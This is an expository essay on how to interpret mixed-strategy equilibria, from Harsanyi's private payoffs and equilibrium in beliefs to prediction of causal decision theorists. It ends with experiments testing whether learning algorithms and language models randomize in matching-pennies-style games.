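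This equilibrium requires the seller to match the recommendation to the buyer's needs while indifferent between recommendations. If the buyer doesn't know the exact profit margins, the seller will almost certainly prefer one recommendation and make it regardless of what the buyer needs, so the buyer learns nothing from it. Barton proves more generally that players whose preferences are even slightly private do not act on information unless it affects their own payoffs or is informative about other players' strategies. Such equilibria can sometimes still hold if the information matters slightly to the player or is correlated with what others know. The coin game avoids the problem because its equilibrium requires only that players show heads with the right frequency, which private bonuses can produce.

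Harsanyi's theorem is also less reliable for games with several stages, because even simple ones can have equilibria that are not regular. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) use this to test which equilibria are credible, by adding private disturbances to every possible ending of such a game and checking which equilibria survive.

### Equilibrium in beliefs

A mix can also describe a population. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, imagines pairing people at random from two large groups, one for each role. In the coin game, a third of each group might always show heads and the rest always tails. Nobody randomizes, but anyone who has played often enough will learn that an opponent shows heads with probability 1/3. No one gains by switching, so the pattern can persist. This explains where the players' credences come from, but only in games that people play repeatedly against changing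 opponents.

For a single game between two particular people, the usual proposal is to read the equilibrium as a description of what the players believe, called an equilibrium in beliefs. On this reading, each player picks a definite action. Row's mix is Column's credence about what Row will do, and Column's mix is Row's credence about what Column will do.

In 1995 Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that two players' credences must have this form if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's credences about what they will do. Suppose Row has a credence of 0.4 that Column will show heads. Heads is then Row's only best reply. Column knows this credence and knows that Row is rational, so he is certain that Row will show heads, and his own best reply is tails. But Row also knows Column's credence and can work out that Column will show tails,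 which contradicts Row's credence of 0.4. Every pair of credences except 1/3 and 1/3 leads to a similar contradiction. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger needed stronger assumptions.

Gibbard had suggested something similar in his comments on McClennen. He imagines Dick and Jane playing a zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium. The correct theory of rationality might permit Jane more than one action. Dick could then know the theory, Jane's situation and that she is rational, and still not know what she will do, or even what chance she gives each action. For the equilibrium to hold, Dick's credences about Jane must match her equilibrium mix, but she may use any mix of the tied actions or choose either one for certain. Gibbard admits that he doesn't know how to develop this into a fully satisfactory theory.

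He also gives a reason why two deterministic players cannot both predict each other. In the Ghanaian game of ampeh, two girls jump and land on one foot. One tries to match the other's foot, and the other tries to avoid a match. Suppose two robots play, and each can read the other's program. If both could predict the other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one must remain uncertain, even though neither uses a random device.

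This reading accepts part of the indifference objection, since Row doesn't need to use the equilibrium mix. But then we can predict very little about behaviour from the equilibrium. Row may show heads and Column tails, which loses Row 1, even though both hold exactly the equilibrium credences. Making the same choices in every game would also be consistent with those credences, though each player would soon have evidence against the credences.

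### Where the beliefs come from

Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players know each other's credences, but do not explain how the players came to know them. Common knowledge of rationality does not explain this either. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out its consequences in 1984, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) describe in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. One discards every strategy that is not a best reply to any credence about the opponent, then every strategy that is not a best reply to any credence that rules out the opponent's discarded strategies, and so on. The strategies that remain are called rationalizable.

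In the coin game, as in matching pennies, every action is rationalizable. Row can show heads because she expects Column to show heads. She can expect this because she thinks he expects tails from her. She can think that because she supposes he thinks she expects tails from him, and that he thinks she expects this because she believes he expects heads from her. The chain then returns to its start and can repeat forever. Neither player is irrational at any step, and Row can justify any credence about Column, from 0 to 1, in this way.

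Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a way to narrow the possibilities that Harsanyi first proposed. Perhaps two people with exactly the same information should form the same credences. Suppose there is only one rational credence about each player, and both players can work it out. Each then knows what the other believes, so Aumann and Brandenburger's argument applies and the credences must be 1/3. But this assumes that the facts of the game determine a unique rational credence. If more than one action can be rational for Jane, as Gibbard suggests, then more than one credence about her may be rational for Dick.

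Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, propose a psychological source instead. Before playing a game once, a player imagines many rounds of it. In each imagined round, both players choose a best reply to how often the other has chosen each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games these frequencies approach an equilibrium. Hendon and colleagues suggest that a mixed equilibrium can therefore describe what an outside observer should expect of the players. This gives a basis for a credence of 1/3, but only for people who think this way. An opponent who knew where Row's reasoning started, how she broke ties and when she stopped could repeat her reasoning and predict her choice exactly.

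### The fear of being found out

Neither private payoffs nor equilibrium in beliefs gives a player a reason to randomize. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) provide a reason by supposing that each player assigns some probability to the opponent finding out that player's mixed strategy. This probability differs between players, and each knows only their own.

Suppose Row thinks there is a 1/10 chance that Column will discover Row's mix, though not the result of the die roll, and choose the best reply to it. If Column doesn't discover the mix, Row expects him to show heads with probability 1/3, so every strategy is worth 1/3 to Row. If Column does discover it, always showing heads is worth −1, but the equilibrium mix is still worth 1/3. Overall, always showing heads and always showing tails are each worth 0.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The equilibrium mix is worth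 1/3 in both cases, so its overall value is higher than that of any alternative.

CDT now requires Row to mix. Row's choice helps to cause Column's reply, because Column may learn the mix, whereas in the earlier case of a reliable predictor it was only evidence of the reply. The security argument is therefore now part of an ordinary expected utility calculation. Row's credence that an uninformed Column will show heads also doesn't have to be exact. With a 1/10 chance of discovery, the 1/3 mix remains strictly best if that credence is anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.37.

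Reny and Robson prove that in almost all two-player games this approach can approximate any regular equilibrium, with almost every player strictly preferring what they do. They interpret an equilibrium mix as a combination of deliberate randomizing and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization a player will use. Players randomize deliberately when the best replies run in a cycle, as in the coin game, though even there the reason to mix depends on some chance that their plan will be discovered. In Schwarz's example of two friends who want to meet, that chance gives neither friend a reason to mix, because a friend whose plan becomes known does best to go to the better party for certain.

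## Predicting artificial agents that play games

An opponent who can read a program's code or run a copy of it can probably discover how it will play. Suppose an observer knows that Row is a program that maximizes causal expected utility, and that the coin game has one equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability 1/3. The observer may want to predict Row's next action, how often Row will show heads over many games, or whether Row will randomize at all.

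Those two facts don't answer any of these questions. To predict the next action, the observer also needs Row's credence that Column will show heads. Row will show heads if it is 0.34 and tails if it is 0.33. If it is exactly 1/3, the observer has to know how Row breaks ties. Row's long-run frequencies depend on how its credence and its tie-breaking vary between games. A mix of actions is never worth more than the best action in it, so CDT never requires randomizing unless the act of randomizing affects what happens.

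### Programs that can read each other

Gibbard's two ampeh-playing robots cannot both predict each other in time, even though each can read the other's whole program. They therefore lack computing power rather than information. A more powerful program could predict them both, and Gibbard concludes that for every possible program there is a more powerful one.

Robots like these can imitate randomness with a complicated calculation, but a powerful enough observer could repeat the calculation and predict their moves. A program that shows heads exactly a third of the time may be unpredictable to its opponent even though a faster observer could predict each move. True randomness would prevent this, and keeping the calculation secret could also protect a robot.

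### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe how someone could profit from predicting a causal decision theorist. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he takes contains money only if she was wrong, so on average it holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and he loses $0.25.

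Under CDT, he should buy one anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, for an expected gain of at least $0.50. Under EDT, he should buy nothing, because taking either box is evidence that it is empty.

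Here an observer can predict from CDT alone that the buyer will take a box, though not which one. The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she predicts the buyer's choice with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04.

The coin game is similar if Column predicts Row's side with 75% accuracy. Whatever Row's credence about which side Column will show, the better of heads and tails seems to be worth at least 1/3, but Row actually averages 0 from showing heads and −1/2 from showing tails.

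Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it, and under CDT he should pay to cancel. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

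If the buyer chooses a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, she predicts his choice correctly only half the time, and he gains $0.50 on average. But CDT gives him no reason to toss the coin, even if he thinks the boxes are equally likely to contain money. A program that breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and it keeps losing money.

A buyer who insists on a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once he has made it, would have to use the coin. But no option is ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomize. If she instead empties the boxes when she sees him toss the coin, he has a causal reason under CDT not to randomize, so he picks a box outright and loses money as before.

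A defender of CDT might reply that an agent this predictable isn't following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that anyone with the source code can predict a deterministic program perfectly, so on this view no such program could follow CDT. They suggest that a CDT buyer might avoid the loss by using a range of credences and judging each option by its lowest expected value across that range, which would lead the buyer to decline both boxes.

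### Learning without a reason to mix

Programs that play a game many times can approach equilibrium frequencies without any reason to prefer them. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every past round. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) restates the classic theorem that when two no-regret learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the approximation improves as their average regret falls.

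Suppose that after many rounds of the coin game the two players' average regrets add up to 0.02. Row's best single action would then have earned at most 1/3 + 0.02 per round, since otherwise the regrets would add up to more than 0.02. Heads would have earned Row 4q − 1 per round and tails 1 − 2q, where q is now Column's average frequency of heads, so q must lie between 0.323 and 0.338.

The players' current strategies may never settle. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study learners that choose the mixed strategy that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on too few actions. They prove that an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if each player has a unique best reply, which is never true of a mixed equilibrium. Earlier work they cite found that in zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium,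 almost all paths circle the equilibrium if the learners adjust continuously and move away from it if they adjust in discrete steps. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) proves a related result for learners that respond to their opponent's past actions.

In the coin game, Row moves towards heads as long as Column shows heads more than a third of the time. Once Row shows heads more than a third of the time, Column moves towards tails. This makes tails better for Row, and when Row has moved far enough towards tails, Column moves back towards heads. An observer can use the theorem to predict the long-run averages, but needs to know where the players are in the cycle to predict their next actions.

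A learner whose options are nearly tied also has little reason to move toward equilibrium. In simulations of repeated matching pennies, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found that one type of learner used its two actions in a ratio as high as 9:1, though the equilibrium ratio is 1:1. Rewards still stayed even in almost every match-up, so the learner lost little by departing from the equilibrium ratio. The theory also predicts less outside two-player zero-sum games. There, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), no-regret learning leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. In these patterns, the players' choices may depend on each other, which a mixed Nash equilibrium rules out.

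### Learners with a taste for randomness

Some learners prefer to mix because their designers reward mixing. Such a learner maximizes its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its strategy, where τ is a positive number that sets how much entropy counts. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest when the actions are equally likely. To maximize the sum, the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). Flokas and colleagues derive the same exponential rule for learners that add up their past payoffs.

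Heads is worth 6q − 2 more than tails to Row, and 6p − 2 less than tails to Column. If both players follow this rule:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(6q − 2)/τ))

q = 1/(1 + exp((6p − 2)/τ))

With τ at 1, Row shows heads with probability 0.466 and Column with probability 0.311. With τ at 0.1, the probabilities are 0.346 and 0.323, and both approach 1/3 as τ approaches zero. Each player strictly prefers its own mix to every other. But the entropy term alone doesn't favour the equilibrium mix. If Column showed heads exactly a third of the time, Row's best strategy would be to show heads half the time.

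Harsanyi's players, who had private bonuses for showing heads, can produce the same frequencies. If the bonuses follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with scale τ, the formulas for p and q are identical. So we can't tell from frequencies alone whether an agent randomizes. Someone who saw a player's private bonus could predict that player's choice, whereas someone who knew everything about the entropy learner's payoffs and beliefs could predict only its probabilities.

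### Reinforcement learning with a predictor

A value-based reinforcement learner uses its past rewards to estimate how much each action earns, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments that respond to the learner's policy, as a predictor would. In such environments, these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may fail to converge to the best policy.

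Once a value-based learner's policy settles, the predictor's response settles too. The learner's estimates then reflect what each action earns against that response, and the learner moves towards any action that earns more than its current one. In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and another contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that always leaves it gets the million. But whenever a value-based learner tries taking both boxes, it earns $1,000 more than it would have otherwise, so it cannot settle on leaving the $1,000.

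### Raising one player's own prize

When a game's equilibrium frequencies are 50-50, matching them is weak evidence that a player reasons strategically. A sharper test is to raise only Row's prize for matching on heads, as the bystander did in the coin game. In equilibrium, this changes how often Column plays heads, but not how often Row does.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran this test on 50 students, who played three versions of the game once each for money. Their players chose Top or Bottom and Left or Right, which correspond to heads and tails here. Row's equilibrium frequency of heads is 50% in all three versions. In the first, Row earned 80 cents for any match and 40 cents otherwise, and Column earned the reverse. Players in both roles showed heads 48% of the time, about as close to equilibrium as 25 people per role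 allow. When Row's prize for matching on heads rose to $3.20, 96% of Row players showed heads. When it fell to 44 cents, only 8% did.

Row players who responded to their own prize were not making a mistake. With the $3.20 prize, 16% of Column players showed heads, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. Against these players, heads earned Row 84.8 cents on average and tails 73.6 cents, so a causal decision theorist with accurate credences would have shown heads every time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that a model combining noisy choice with risk aversion fits such results very well. The exponential rule above also makes choice noisy, and it predicts that players respond to their own prize. With τ at 1, adding 2 to Row's prize for heads in the coin game raises Row's predicted frequency of heads from 0.466 to 0.511.

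In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave a version of this game to six language models, three open-weight and three commercial. Each decision was made in a fresh conversation, with hypothetical prizes and actions labelled by neutral letters. Foster set Row's prize for matching on heads at two, four or eight times a base amount; eight times gives the same ratio as the $3.20 game. The models reasoned before answering, and in a separate condition they could also request random numbers. The table gives percentages for the largest prize.

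| | Row shows heads | Row shows heads, random numbers available | Row requests a number | Column shows heads | Column shows heads, random numbers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | – | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| People (Goeree and Holt) | 96 | – | – | 16 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 80.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
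| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 1.5 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 73.7 | 54.9 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 92.3 | 46.9 | 30.6 |

Without random numbers, all six models responded to their own prize much as people did. Haiku, Luna, Gemma and Nemotron each showed heads more than 12.5% of the time as Column, so heads was also Row's best reply against the same model. Heads was the wrong reply against Gemini and Qwen, which hardly ever showed heads as Column. Foster notes that Gemini, as Row, expected Column to show heads often enough to make heads worthwhile, but as Column expected Row to go for the large prize and so avoided heads.

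When the prizes were symmetrical, each model chose each action close to 50% of the time overall, but only because Foster listed each action first equally often. In all 1,440 replies as Row, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and the other models did so nearly every time, so the even split didn't come from mixing.

### Choosing not to randomize, and being unable to

A model that shows heads every time may be following a pure strategy or failing to carry out a mixed one. Foster therefore also gave the models a task with no opponent, in which the prompt stated the probability for each action. When the probabilities were unequal and the models had no random numbers, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more probable action. Luna chose the less probable one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found the same pattern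 in eight earlier models. When asked for a "1" 49% of the time, those models gave a "0" nearly every time.

A lack of randomness doesn't explain this, because the models generate text by sampling. Foster found that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, moved the open models' choices in the game towards 50% whether or not that was the equilibrium frequency.

When random numbers were available, all six models requested one in nearly every decision of the stated-probability task, and their frequencies came about as close to the targets as perfect randomizing would. The models that still showed heads nearly every time in the game were therefore choosing not to randomize. Gemma requested a number in 98% of its game decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when Row's prize for heads was larger. Haiku requested one in nearly all of its game decisions and came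 close to equilibrium in both roles. Foster acknowledges that the offer of a random number may have given the models the idea of randomizing.

In a random sample of replies from games with unequal prizes, all 16 of Gemma's and all 12 of Qwen's calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. One reply noted that the model would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Some replies in Column's role chose tails because it had the larger probability in the equilibrium mix. In others, Gemma concluded that it would earn the same from either action against an opponent who anticipated its choice, so it chose the action with the higher joint earnings for the two players. A model that always breaks the tie in the same way becomes predictable.

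Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do so by giving language models a random choice in every round of a game. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and races them one at a time, and choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium. Weaker models mostly ignored the random choices, whatever the prompt. Stronger models followed them more often when the prompt stated the equilibrium, but against weak opponents they stopped randomizing and exploited those opponents' habits. CDT recommends the same, because the available choices no longer have equal expected utility when the opponent is predictable.

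### Patterns between rounds

A model's next action may be easy to predict even when its action frequencies match the equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against each other, with a prompt that mentioned the 50-50 equilibrium. When asked for an action without reasoning, three larger models came very close to 50-50, but by alternating between heads and tails. In some runs without random sampling, one player won every round although both matched the equilibrium frequencies exactly.

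Foster's models behaved similarly when they could see their own earlier choices. When told to choose each action half the time, five of the six switched actions between consecutive decisions 80–99% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws. All 48 of Gemma's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each action, while independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested whether players' choices in rock-paper-scissors depended on the previous round's outcome, and found significant dependence in 63 of 126 runs by six language models and in 36 of 90 human players.

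An opponent can also learn a model's habits from other copies of it, even before a game played only once. To measure this, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action, then tested that action against the other half. Without random numbers, opponents earned between 16% and 56% more than their equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. When the models could request random numbers, the gains fell to between 4% and 14% against four of them, and Foster detected no gain against Haiku or Luna.
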